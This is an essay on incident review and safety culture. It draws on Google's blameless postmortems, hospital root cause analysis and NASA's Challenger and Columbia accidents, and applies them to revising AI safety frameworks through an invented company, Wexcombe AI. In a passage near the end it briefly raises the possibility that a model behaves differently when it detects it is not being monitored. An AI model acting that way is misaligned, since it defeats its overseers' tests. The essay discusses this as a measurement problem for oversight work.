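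Google's example of a bad postmortem blames several employees by name and accuses people of "careless ignorance". Google argues that public shaming makes staff afraid to take risks and may lead them to hide important facts, so it tries to reward openness instead. At a company meeting in 2014, an engineer described how his release had taken down a critical service for four minutes. He had reversed it immediately, and his colleagues gave him two small bonuses and a round of applause. It is unclear whether they would have been as generous after a much longer outage.

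Allspaw thinks engineers are still accountable under blameless review, since they have to help prevent the next failure and teach others about it. His argument that fear discourages honesty is convincing, but neither he nor Google compares reviews that protect staff with reviews that do not.

### What hospitals learned from root cause analysis

Since the 1990s, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has required root cause analysis after the most serious incidents. In *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017) examined 302 analyses that a large teaching hospital in New York State conducted between 2001 and 2008. For each one, a team of six to eight people usually met once or twice, interviewed those involved and agreed on a report.

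In 196 of the 302 cases, the team proposed no remedy. The other 106 analyses produced 499 remedies, or almost five each. (The paper's abstract gives a total of 731, but its percentages only fit 499.)

| Remedy | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 100 | 20.0% |
| Changing a process | 98 | 19.6% |
| Reinforcing an existing policy | 76 | 15.2% |
| Changing a policy | 44 | 8.8% |
| Counselling staff | 34 | 6.8% |
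| Changing forms or paperwork | 28 | 5.6% |
| Changing the physical environment | 24 | 4.8% |
| Changing computer systems | 23 | 4.6% |
| Other | 72 | 14.4% |

Training, counselling and reinforcing policies made up 42% of the total. After surgeons left a sponge inside a patient, one team concluded that "our counting policy is effective as written despite this occurrence" and proposed emphasising the policy again at staff meetings.

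The same kinds of accident kept happening. Over the eight years, the hospital analysed 25 cases of objects left inside patients, 13 errors in giving medicines and nine operations or procedures on the wrong part of the body. Kellogg and colleagues suggest that the accidents recurred because the remedies were poor.

They may be right, but these are counts, not recurrence rates. The hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year. If that number was typical of the whole period, the hospital left an object inside roughly one patient in 11,000. There could have been more such cases without the reviews. To find out, someone would need to compare the rate before and after each remedy and check whether staff had carried it out.

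These reviews were also not fully blameless, because each team had to decide whether the care had met the required standard and could attribute a failure to an individual practitioner. The study is therefore better evidence about how organisations choose remedies than about what happens when they remove blame.

*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a more striking failure. During a routine cataract operation, a surgeon implanted the wrong lens. The investigation found that two lenses had been in the room and that staff had not double-checked them properly. The hospital wrote a protocol stressing the surgeon's responsibility for choosing the lens, trained staff, improved its documentation and put up a poster about double-checking. A year later, another surgeon at the same hospital chose and implanted the wrong lens. The hospital had made the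 surgeon more responsible for avoiding the mistake without making it harder to make.

Peerally and colleagues give several reasons why such reviews change little. The name "root cause" encourages people to look for one cause when several usually combine. Local staff often investigate without the specialist skills of accident investigators in other industries, and they work to a deadline, so finishing the report can become the goal. Hospitals also tend to study each incident separately and share little with one another. By various estimates, hospitals carry out only 45% to 70% of recommended actions.

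Some causes are also outside the hospital's control. If a manufacturer makes two medicines look almost identical, the hospital can't redesign the packaging, so it may respond by telling nurses to read labels carefully. AI companies have the same problem when a weakness is in software they buy or a test someone else designed. A review should be able to recommend action by a supplier, a competitor or a government, even if the company can't require it.

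### Weak and strong remedies

Safety engineers often rank remedies by how much they depend on people behaving perfectly. The strongest remove the hazard, weaker ones put a barrier in front of it, and the weakest warn people about it. The table applies this ranking to possible remedies for Google's outage and for an imagined AI incident.

| Remedy | Google's outage | A model under test reaches the internet |
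|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Make an empty list mean "no machines" | Test the model on machines with no outside connection |
| Guard against it | Limit how many machines one command can affect | Block unapproved traffic and stop the test automatically |
| Warn people | Tell engineers to check the list before trying again | Remind staff to check the network settings |

The ranking is a useful prompt, but it may not predict what works. Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2017), in *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, classified 42 remedies planned by teams at four British hospitals. The teams were looking for hazards before an accident happened, yet 35 of their remedies fell into a weak category, administrative controls.

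Liberati and colleagues think the category is too broad. It includes both a poster and a pharmacist who checks patients' medicines on the ward, and training can mean a lecture or a realistic group simulation. They argue that a remedy should fit its problem, so if staff do not know how to do a procedure, teaching them may work better than new equipment. This makes Kellogg and colleagues' results harder to interpret, because experts call a remedy "weak" when they expect it to work badly, whether or not it has failed in practice.

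Direct evidence is scarce. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, a review of research on hospital investigations, found no study with comprehensive data on whether incidents recurred. In one study, local managers said that 84% of 277 completed actions had made things better or much better, and that none had made them worse. These ratings are encouraging, but managers may rate changes in their own departments generously.

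The NHS has since replaced root cause analysis with reviews that focus on how parts of a system interact. Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, compared seven reports of each kind at one mental health trust. The average quality score rose from 1.09 to 1.73 out of 2. The new reports contained 136 remedies, up from 57, but most were still in the weakest category. The number of remedies that would change the physical environment fell from two to none. Seven reports of each kind are too few to judge the national reform, but they show that a more thoughtful investigation can still result in another instruction to staff.

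One reason may be that reviewers recommend what they know how to do and are allowed to do. *Our first review* also found mostly weak recommendations in Hong Kong's public hospitals, and attributed them to reviewers' lack of training in systems thinking and the complicated process for making large changes across the organisation.

A safety framework is largely an administrative control, because it sets rules for people to follow. Rewording a rule may be worthwhile, but a developer should also ask whether it could build the rule into its systems. For example, the automatic stop in OpenAI's Control Room system depends much less on anyone's judgement than OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts, which people have to follow under pressure. A developer could state in its change note which kind of remedy it chose and why it did not choose a stronger one.

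### Does blameless review protect leaders?

Google asks reviewers to assume that everyone had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had. This assumption is fair to an engineer handling an emergency at night, but it is less reasonable for an executive who approves a release after seeing a failed safety test, because the review may mainly need to establish whether that decision was right.

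Google's workbook includes an invented vice-president who says someone must have known a plan was bad and asks why nobody listened to that person. Google suggests steering the discussion towards whether there were warning signs and why people might have dismissed them. That is usually a better question, but if the vice-president dismissed the warnings, the new wording makes it easier to avoid discussing that.

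A review can describe a leader's decision without recommending a punishment. It could record that the head of research approved a restart, what she knew at the time, what nobody had told her and what deadline she was trying to meet. Leaving out her name would do little to hide her identity, because everyone knows who the head of research is. The review can still avoid insulting her or judging her decision with hindsight.

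Leaders may also hide things if they fear for their jobs, so they need some of the same protection as engineers, but less of it, because they have more power over the conditions that cause mistakes, including budgets, staffing and deadlines. Their subordinates should not be the only people reviewing their decisions. Peerally and colleagues warn that investigators may stop at a cause that is convenient for everyone, and that hierarchy influences what they write. If an AI company's chief executive made the decision, the board or an outside reviewer should lead the review and decide separately whether discipline is necessary.

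### Just culture

Allspaw's approach draws on the work of Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher. Dekker criticises what he calls the "Bad Apple Theory", the idea that an organisation can eliminate errors by removing the people who make them. He supports a just culture, in which an organisation tries to learn from honest errors while still holding people accountable.

It is difficult to decide which errors are honest. In his book *Just Culture*, Dekker argues that no clear line separates honest errors from blameworthy ones. People draw the line after the event, when they already know the outcome, and the same action can look careless after a disaster and sensible after a success. He therefore thinks the more important question is who draws it. Staff should know before an incident who will decide, and those people should understand the work.

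Many hospitals have tried to make the decision more objective with flowcharts that classify a person's actions. Peerally and colleagues object that these tools can reduce a messy situation to "acceptable" or "unacceptable". They still want accountability, and say it is clearly wrong to ignore blatant violations or neglect. They propose that investigators concentrate on learning and refer certain cases to a regulator or the courts, under rules everyone knows in advance.

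At Etsy, the engineers who do the work help decide what counts as appropriate behaviour. This makes the standard realistic, but colleagues may be too forgiving of one another. This arrangement would not be enough by itself at an AI company, because the public would bear much of the harm from a serious mistake.

It would still be easy to tell an honest error, such as misunderstanding an ambiguous testing rule, from deleting a bad result to meet a deadline. A team that routinely skips a required check would be harder to judge. Before punishing anyone, the company should find out why skipping it became normal. The check may take too long or no longer detect anything useful, in which case the framework needs to change. If managers knew about the problem and did nothing, they share the responsibility.

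Accountability can also mean giving a full explanation and helping to put things right. Code for America's *From Accident to Investment* calls this "forward-looking accountability". It works well for most mistakes, but it would not be enough for someone who knowingly exposed others to serious danger.

### How legal risk affects the record

Lawyers and blameless reviewers would both remove a phrase like "careless ignorance" from a review, since it is unfair to staff and would sound bad in court. They disagree more about recording what staff expected and assumed. A good review might record that staff saw a warning and decided it was harmless, but in a lawsuit the same sentence could help show that the company knew about the danger.

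Staff who worry about this may discuss the causes of an incident aloud but write down only the repair. Peerally and colleagues note that hospital reports do not always reflect what investigators discussed, although they attribute this mainly to hierarchy, working relationships and competing interests. They also point out that legal and disciplinary processes continue alongside supposedly blame-free reviews. Telling staff they will not be blamed is misleading if a court can later use their account against them.

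Companies can ask lawyers to commission an investigation, which may keep some of its findings confidential in court. CrowdStrike worked on the Hugging Face breach for OpenAI's lawyers, though OpenAI has not said whether confidentiality was a reason. American hospitals can also share safety analysis with approved patient safety organisations. A 2005 federal law protects much of that analysis, but not the original medical records.

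A similar law for AI companies could encourage more honest reviews, as long as it did not let them hide the basic facts from regulators or from people they had harmed. Until then, a company could keep legal advice separate from the factual record and let its lawyers correct errors, but require them to explain any deletion to the board. Otherwise, the next team to revise the framework may never learn what staff originally assumed.

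### Reporting problems at Anthropic

A review can begin only if somebody reports a problem. Anthropic has an RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy for reporting suspected violations of its safety framework. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, has analysed who can use the policy and how.

Anthropic wrote its reporting policy mainly for employees and board members, but AIWI thinks it also seems to cover research partners and organisations that evaluate models. If so, the policy could give outside evaluators a formal way to report problems they notice during their work.

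Anthropic's staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service. The reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, so some will concern the officer's own decisions. In version 2.0 of its framework, Anthropic promised a way to send reports about the officer's conduct to the board instead.

Anthropic promises not to retaliate against staff who report incidents, and they can stay anonymous. Anonymity may be less useful when only a few people know about an incident, because the details can reveal who reported it.

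Anthropic released an update internally in February 2026 and posted it publicly on 24 March. Anthropic says the update expands the reporting channels and lets employees ask informally about a possible violation. The informal route could be especially useful for revising the framework, because an employee who is unsure about a rule may be willing to ask a question long before they would accuse a colleague of breaking it. Staff could have used such a route before they replaced the sample autonomy tests in the first policy.

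Protection against retaliation is narrower than blameless review because it only means that the company should not punish someone for making a report. An engineer who reports that she forgot to use an important technique when testing a model also needs to know whether she will be disciplined for forgetting it. Anthropic could promise not to discipline staff for their own honest mistakes if they report them promptly, and list exceptions such as falsifying results.

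The policy also covers only suspected violations of the framework, and AIWI notes that Anthropic handles other misconduct under separate, unpublished policies. Since the 2026 rewrite, there are fewer firm promises that an employee could report the company for breaking. A rule can also fail even when everyone follows it. For such problems, Anthropic has a general forum where employees can share concerns and suggest safety improvements, and an emergency system for potentially harmful uses of its models.

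The people revising the framework should see what comes through all of these channels, but they do not need to know who made each report. If several employees ask about the same clause, the company can count the questions, rewrite the clause and check whether the questions stop.

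## NASA between the Challenger and Columbia accidents

NASA, the US space agency, lost two space shuttles, Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, and Columbia, in February 2003. Each accident killed seven astronauts. A presidential commission investigated the Challenger accident, whereas hospitals that repeat an accident have usually investigated the first one themselves, often in a hurry. NASA also reorganised its management and safety staff after Challenger, but investigators found many of the same failings after Columbia.

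### How O-ring damage became acceptable

Two solid rocket boosters helped lift the shuttle. The contractor Morton Thiokol built each one from segments, and every joint between segments had two rubber O-rings, the second a backup, to keep hot gas from escaping. On Challenger's last flight, a joint in the right booster leaked.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) traced the problem back to 1977, when the joint opened slightly in a pressure test. Thiokol had expected it to close. An engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was in charge of the boosters, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable", but NASA did not change it.

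The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls what followed the normalisation of deviance. As *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, summarises it, people redefine something abnormal as normal a little at a time. The O-ring record shows how this happened:

1. Engineers saw something the design had ruled out. NASA and Thiokol had expected hot gas never to touch the rings, but after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that it had eroded one by 0.053 inches. Nobody mentioned this at the readiness review for the next flight.
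2. They worked out how much damage the joint could tolerate. After a flight in February 1984 eroded rings in two joints, Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. On this margin of about 5%, NASA accepted some erosion and kept flying.
3. The tolerable amount became the standard. Reviewers now asked whether new damage was within their experience, and paid less attention to why there was any. Meanwhile NASA had raised the pressure it used to check the joints for leaks, which blew holes in the protective putty and gave hot gas a path to the rings. In the nozzle joints, damage rose from 12% of flights at the lowest pressure to 88% at the highest.
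4. They judged worse damage by the new standard. In January 1985, on the coldest launch so far, gas got past some of the main rings, and heat reached a backup ring for the first time. Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable". On a flight that April, a main ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed at all. Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone had dealt with the problem. He then waived it for six flights in a row.
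5. Senior managers heard less and less of this. Marshall's 18-page briefing on the January damage identified cold as a factor. At the top-level review it had become a single chart that did not mention temperature. Headquarters apparently never learned of the launch constraint. Vaughan calls this loss of information between layers of management "structural secrecy".

NASA made its formal rating of the joint stricter during this period, but the change had almost no effect because a waiver was so easy to get. In December 1982, Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not work and moved the joint into the most serious category, in which one failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules did not allow such a design without a waiver, so the agency approved one the following March, less than a week before a launch. Managers still believed the backup would nearly always work, and some paperwork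 showed the old rating even after the accident.

The night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for warmer weather. Marshall's managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. The Commission found that the officials who made the final decision did not know that the engineers still opposed the launch.

The people in that discussion compared the temperatures of flights that had ring damage and saw no clear pattern. NASA also had data on the undamaged flights, but nobody had included it in the comparison. When the Commission added those flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below, and on only three of the 20 at 66°F (19°C) or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four coldest flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300.

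### Did managers know they were gambling?

The main objection to Vaughan's account is that she is too kind to NASA's managers. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, called the decisions "a kind of Russian roulette", in which NASA lowered its standards each time it got away with a risk. On this reading, managers could see the danger and kept flying because they had much to lose by stopping, not because they had slowly lost sight of the risk.

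Events in the six months before the Challenger launch support this. In July 1985, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his vice-president in writing of "a catastrophe of the highest order" if the same failure occurred in a joint between segments. In December, Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. When the Commission asked Brian Russell, the Thiokol manager who had made the request, why he had done so, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, a record clerk marked the problem closed, an entry Mulloy later called an error.

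In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan replies that "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'". Engineering analysis and repeated successful flights had convinced people that it was safe to fly. Unlike someone playing Russian roulette, who knows that the next shot may kill, NASA's managers thought they had a safety margin, and the undamaged flights among the damaged ones seemed to confirm it.

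Her reply is convincing for the years up to 1984, when engineers as well as managers accepted the erosion, but weaker for late 1985. By then some of the engineers who knew the joint best no longer believed the analysis, and the main ring that never sealed had lost almost twice the 0.090 inches of rubber that Thiokol had once thought possible. Mulloy agreed before the Commission that he had waived the constraint in that case because he thought there was still a margin. He may have sincerely believed this or been gambling, and the record does not show which. The answer may also differ from person to person, since officials at headquarters had never heard of the constraint and so could not have knowingly gambled on it.

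The remedy depends on which account is correct. An organisation can replace or punish managers who knowingly gamble, but if managers sincerely believe the risk is low, their replacements will probably come to believe it too.

### What NASA changed after 1986

The Commission heard witnesses for many hours before it realised that none of them had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the discussion on the night before the launch. The Commission also found that Marshall's head of reliability reported to the director who oversaw hardware development. The chief engineer at headquarters had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on shuttle safety and reliability, and another spent a tenth.

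The Commission made nine recommendations, including one for a safety office that had "direct authority" throughout the agency and was independent of the programmes it checked. It also told NASA to correct Marshall's failure to pass on safety information and to fly only as often as its resources allowed.

NASA carried out many of the recommendations made after the Challenger accident. Its *Implementation of the Recommendations* describes a new shuttle director at headquarters, who alone could approve or waive a launch constraint. Safety staff would take part in the main launch meetings, and NASA would record the meetings and publish minutes. NASA also created a safety office under a new associate administrator, George Rodney, who reported to the head of the agency. His office commissioned or received a study, *Lessons Learned From Challenger* (1988), that listed problems, causes and general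 lessons for all later programmes. Thiokol's joint was redesigned, and the shuttle did not fly again for 32 months.

NASA did not give the new office the direct authority the Commission had asked for. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), each spaceflight centre kept its own safety organisation, which reported to the centre's director, while headquarters set policy and gave advice. Over the decade before Columbia's loss, the shuttle programme's budget fell by 40% in purchasing power, and NASA cut its safety staff on the assumption that contractors would take over more of the work. The Board found one person who held at least three safety positions at once.

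Successful flights made these cuts easier to defend. The shuttle flew 87 missions between the two accidents without losing a crew, but that record is limited evidence that the reforms had worked. Even if every flight had carried a 2% risk of disaster, the chance of 87 safe flights in a row would have been about one in six.

### Foam strikes and the loss of Columbia

The shuttle's external fuel tank was coated in insulating foam. NASA's design rules required a tank that would not shed debris, because the shuttle's heat protection was so fragile that a thumbnail could mark it. On the first flight, in 1981, debris did so much damage that NASA had to replace more than 300 heat-protection tiles. Engineers said afterwards that they would have hesitated to clear the flight if they had known this would happen.

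Shuttles kept landing safely despite falling foam, so NASA staff came to treat foam loss as a maintenance problem. The Board found that a foam ramp near the front of the tank had shed large pieces on seven of the 72 flights with good enough pictures, or about 10%. NASA had not noticed two of the seven until the Board made it look. After the first, in 1983, NASA repaired the tiles and closed the matter without doing anything about the foam. After another, in 1992, one office called the damage an "accepted flight risk" while a second said it was not a safety issue.

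One of NASA's reforms after Challenger was to sort problems into "in-family", meaning familiar and supposedly understood, and "out-of-family", so that staff could concentrate on the unfamiliar ones. Foam strikes were so common that NASA classed them as "in-family", so they got less attention.

In October 2002, a large piece of the ramp broke off and damaged a booster. Managers gave this event a lower status than earlier ones. They set the deadline for dealing with it after the next launch, then postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight as well. They were under pressure to deliver a section of the International Space Station by February 2004, and other technical delays had used up all the slack in the schedule.

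Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of foam from the same ramp hit its left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day and wanted pictures of the wing in orbit. Managers cancelled one request to the Defense Department because it had not gone through the proper channels. They asked another team to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for pictures but did not explain how, and it was hard to show that the wing was damaged without pictures of it. In 1986, managers had similarly expected engineers to prove that a launch was unsafe, although the usual rule was that someone had to prove it was safe.

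Without pictures, the engineers relied on a computer model called Crater, which Boeing's analysts applied to an impact 400 times outside the limits of its validation. The analysts reported that their results were uncertain, but a manager left out the uncertainty when summarising the analysis aloud for the team running the mission. That team's chair, Linda Ham, already regarded foam as a maintenance issue. She was also going to manage launch integration for the next flight, and a serious finding could have delayed it. Columbia broke up during re-entry. The Board thought that a repair or rescue might have saved the crew if NASA had recognised the damage in time.

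This time, safety representatives attended the meetings, as NASA had promised in 1987. According to the Board, they "simply listened and concurred". They depended on the shuttle programme for funding and had few resources to do their own analysis. NASA had carried out the part of the reform that was easy to audit, but left out most of what would have made the reform useful.

The Board concluded that the institutional causes of the Challenger accident "have not been fixed". Its chapter comparing the accidents relies heavily on the normalisation of deviance, but Vaughan largely wrote that chapter, so it is not independent support for the theory. The chapter also contains at least one mistake that favours the theory. It says that NASA moved the booster joint to a less serious category before Challenger, whereas the Rogers Commission's dated documents show NASA moving it to a more serious one.

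The parallel is still strong without her interpretation, because the dates and classifications of the foam strikes come from NASA's own files. Booster engineers had written increasingly worried memos before Challenger, but the Board acknowledged that it found no similar memos about foam, and by 2003 hardly anyone was left to disagree.

### The lessons-learned database

NASA kept its lessons in the Lessons Learned Information System, which had been online since 1994, and required managers to consult it and add to it. The system was meant to save the agency from having to "relearn" the past, according to *Survey of NASA's Lessons Learned Process* (2001), a report by GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

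GAO reported in January 2002, a year before Columbia's last flight, that only 23% of the managers it surveyed had ever entered a lesson in NASA's lessons-learned database. Government Executive's *NASA managers not sharing lessons learned, report says* (2002) attributes this partly to managers being busy and reluctant to discuss past mistakes, and partly to their finding the database hard to search and short of useful lessons. After the accident, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that senior safety managers did not use the database when making decisions.

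Ten years later, little had improved. The NASA Office of Inspector General audited the system in 2012 and judged it to be of "diminishing and questionable value". *NASA IG*, an article on SpacePolicyOnline, reports that the auditors surveyed 28 of the 32 science and spaceflight projects NASA had begun since 2005, and found that only 57% of the project managers used the database and 43% contributed to it. The managers described it as outdated, awkward to use and irrelevant to their projects. The database had cost $782,000 to run the year before, according to Route Fifty's *Is NASA's knowledge management program obsolete?* (2012).

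The rise from 23% to 43% may not be a real improvement, since the two audits surveyed different groups of managers. Low use of the database also doesn't prove that people had forgotten the lessons, because NASA taught them in other ways, such as by revising its policies. A better database would probably not have saved Columbia. Columbia's managers knew about foam and about Challenger, but they needed a reason to connect the two, and someone who believes a problem is routine is unlikely to find that reason by searching a database. US emergency services had much the same trouble acting on lessons they already knew.

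### What carries over to AI safety frameworks

The closest parallel is a threshold that moves as a company approaches it. Google DeepMind's staff, for example, may reset an alert threshold after a model crosses it. Each reset could be sensible, as each decision about the O-rings seemed at the time. NASA's reviewers looked at one flight at a time, so they missed how far their standards had slipped. Anyone approving a reset should therefore see all the earlier ones, alongside the company's original prediction. This also applies to Anthropic's research threshold, which the company has redefined more than once.

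Exceptions deserve the same treatment. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts lets staff continue if they have a good reason. That is sensible, but Mulloy also had what he considered good reasons for each of his six waivers. OpenAI could count how often staff use the exception and have someone outside the research teams review it after the second or third use.

A framework should also specify who has to prove what. Anthropic's 2024 policy rightly put the burden of proof on whoever argued that a model was still below a threshold. Schedule pressure can reverse this burden without anyone changing the written rule, as happened at NASA. An AI company's safety staff also need their own budget and the ability to run their own tests, or they may just go along with what others say in meetings.

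The comparison between NASA and AI developers is weaker on measurement. NASA could recover a booster, take the joint apart and measure the missing rubber. In 1985, Thiokol tested how well a compressed O-ring sprang back. At 100°F (38°C) it kept contact with the metal, at 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F (10°C) it had not regained contact after ten minutes. AI developers have no test that shows as plainly whether a model could help a novice make a weapon, or whether it would behave differently if it could detect that it was not being monitored.

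A changed threshold is therefore weaker evidence of normalisation at an AI company than it was at NASA. Hot gas on an O-ring was a clear departure from the design, however managers later classified it. An AI company that changes a threshold may have found that its first version measured the wrong thing. But a company drifting towards danger could honestly say the same, and outsiders would have no physical evidence, such as a burnt O-ring, to challenge it with.

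AI companies also have less reason than NASA did to rely on past success. NASA flew largely the same shuttle design repeatedly, but a new AI model can do things its predecessors could not, so the safe release of those predecessors is even weaker evidence that the new model will be safe.

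## One framework revision worked through step by step

NASA's managers compared each new case of O-ring damage with earlier damage and lost sight of what engineers had originally expected. A company revising a safety framework is less likely to make the same mistake if it writes down its expectations and keeps them beside a record of what happened. The example in this section shows what those records could look like. The company, Wexcombe AI, is invented, as are its models, staff and figures.

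Under Wexcombe's framework, a model reaches the capability threshold for biological misuse if it scores above the average human expert on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. Wexcombe must then turn on stronger safeguards, mainly filters that block help with dangerous organisms. Staff have 20 working days to assess each new model, and a few early-access customers can use it in the meantime. The company adopts these rules on 1 March and plans to revise them a year later.

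### Writing down expectations

Before the rules take effect, seven members of staff each make five forecasts about the coming year without seeing one another's answers. Wexcombe records the median probability for each forecast, along with the reasoning behind it:

> Forecast 2, dated 1 March, is that in a laboratory trial this year, novices using our best model will complete the set task at least twice as often as novices using only the internet. We give this a 70% probability. We assume that a model that can answer experts' questions can also help a novice with laboratory work. If we are wrong, we will keep the safeguards on while we work out how certain the result is.

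The assumption matters as much as the number because Wexcombe will have to reconsider it if the forecast fails. In the last sentence, the company commits to a response before anyone knows whether the result will be favorable.

Researchers have tried something similar with a real 2025 trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results came out for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 27% of the group using AI would complete all three core tasks, but only 5% did.

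Virologists did worst, with a median forecast of 40%, while people with a strong forecasting record gave 16%. Only 17 virologists took part, so this ranking is uncertain, but Wexcombe should probably ask some good forecasters as well as its own biologists.

Parry and colleagues also asked how people would respond to possible future results. If a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. Wexcombe could ask its staff the same kind of question about its threshold and record which results would make them tighten or relax it.

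### Keeping the log

During the year, staff keep a log of decisions, exceptions and near misses.

| Entry | What staff wrote |
|---|---|
| Decision, 14 June | Model 6 scored 64% on the written test, against an expert average of 52%. The head of safety decided that it had reached the threshold and turned on the stronger filters. Two biologists doubted that the test measures practical skill. |
| Exception, 2 September | The assessment of Model 7 has passed its 20-day limit. The chief executive let 40 early-access customers keep using the model until we finish. This is the first exception to the rule. |
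| Near miss, 19 November | A contractor found that our filters did not scan uploaded files from 17 to 20 October. We found no harmful requests. By luck, few customers had the upload feature yet. |

Legal definitions of an incident are too narrow for this log. California officials said that even the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) offers a broader definition, which counts an event as a near miss if it carried a reasonably foreseeable risk of becoming an incident. But that document focuses on AI agents that act without instructions, and biological misuse usually starts with a person asking for help. Wexcombe therefore also logs any period when a safeguard failed or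 staff could not tell whether it was working.

Anyone at the company can add an entry. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

Each entry links to the evidence behind it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend keeping three kinds of technical record:

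- activity logs, which cover what went into and came out of the model and the software around it, including the model's written reasoning
- documentation of the system and of what changed between versions
- details of the tools an agent used and any errors they produced

Sidhu and colleagues add records about the organisation, such as which safeguards it had documented, what it assumed about risk, and who could approve decisions or escalate problems. Wexcombe will need these records most when it revises the threshold, because it has to find out why staff trusted the written test. Technical logs can show that Model 6 scored 64%, but not why anyone thought the score mattered.

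The company also has to keep the evidence long enough. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing complete activity logs for a default period and extending it when an investigation needs more time. They note that Anthropic's default was 30 days. Wexcombe has the same default, so by the time the contractor noticed the filter fault, the company had deleted the first three days of records and could check only the last. Wexcombe should keep a longer record of whether each safeguard was running, which takes little space and need not contain customer conversations.

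The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to support automatic logging so that investigators can reconstruct how the systems functioned. However, *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) warns against assuming that legal compliance gives investigators everything they need.

### The review and the outside reader

The following February, eight people who worked under the rules meet for two half-days. A facilitator who did not write the rules takes them through the forecasts and the log, much as in an after-action review. They record what they conclude about each forecast:

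> **Finding 2 (9 February)** We expected novices to succeed at least twice as often with the model as without it. In the trial, 6 of 80 succeeded with it and 5 of 80 without. We had treated a high test score as a sign of practical help. We now doubt that it is one, but the trial was too small to show that the model is safe.

The last sentence is there to keep Wexcombe from concluding too much from the result. Novices with the model succeeded 1.2 times as often as those without it, but a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 3.8. The forecast counts as wrong because the observed ratio was below two, yet the model could still have more than doubled the true success rate. To rule out a doubling at this success rate, Wexcombe would need about 240 people in each group, even if both groups did equally well.

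An independent biosecurity specialist then reads the full log and can open the evidence behind any entry. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies set up secure access for incident investigators, for example on their own premises, and Wexcombe uses the same arrangement for its reader. She checks every exception and near miss, plus a random sample of other entries, and writes her own note:

> **Outside reader, 20 February** I compared 30 of the 180 entries with the evidence. The entry for 19 November should have included the fact that staff could check only one of the four days. Emails also show that sales staff asked for a longer assessment limit on 11 August, three weeks before the first overrun.

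She would probably have missed both points if Wexcombe had given her only a summary of the log. The emails matter when the company decides whether to change the limit.

### Options and dissent

Wexcombe considers four changes.

| Option | Direction | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the pass mark on the written test | Looser | No. The trial was too small to show that models above the current mark are safe. |
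| Keep the stronger safeguards on until a trial rules out a doubling of novices' success | Tighter | Yes. The old rules did not specify when they could come off. |
| Extend the assessment limit from 20 to 30 working days | Looser | Yes, but only after the next model. |
| Close early access until staff finish the assessment | Tighter | No. Early customers find faults that staff miss. |

The head of biosecurity disagrees with the last two decisions, and the company records her reasons:

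> Dissent, 24 February. I would close early access. Forty customers are too many for a model we have not assessed, and if assessments run late we should hire more testers. I would reopen early access if the next three assessments gave us no reason to change a safeguard.

Because she has said what would change her mind, the people doing the next review can compare her view with what has happened since. They couldn't do that with a note that "some staff had concerns."

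### Publishing the reasons

Wexcombe publishes the old and new rules, with every change marked, and a separate entry for each change:

> Change 2 loosens the limit for assessing a new model from 20 to 30 working days, starting with the model after Model 8. Early-access customers may therefore use an unassessed model for two weeks longer. One of last year's four assessments took 31 days because we had to repeat some tests. Sales staff had asked for a longer limit before this happened. The head of biosecurity disagreed and would have closed early access. We think it is 80% likely that every assessment will finish within the new limit. An outside reader will check this on 1 December. If any assessment has overrun, or nobody has done the check, the 20-day limit returns.

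Real change notes are usually much less complete. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of companies' safety frameworks with the companies' own accounts of what had changed. For 64% of the 392 material changes across eight revisions, readers could not tell from the company's account both what had changed and in which direction. For 30%, the account did not mention even the general kind of commitment that had changed. For instance, Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, while removing from a research threshold the example of "2x" as substantial acceleration.

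Companies also left out a larger share of the changes that weakened a commitment (70%) than of those that strengthened one (52%). These figures are somewhat uncertain because language models helped code the changes and no second person coded them independently. The models' codes differed mainly on whether a change was fully or only partly announced, so the 64% is less certain than the 30%.

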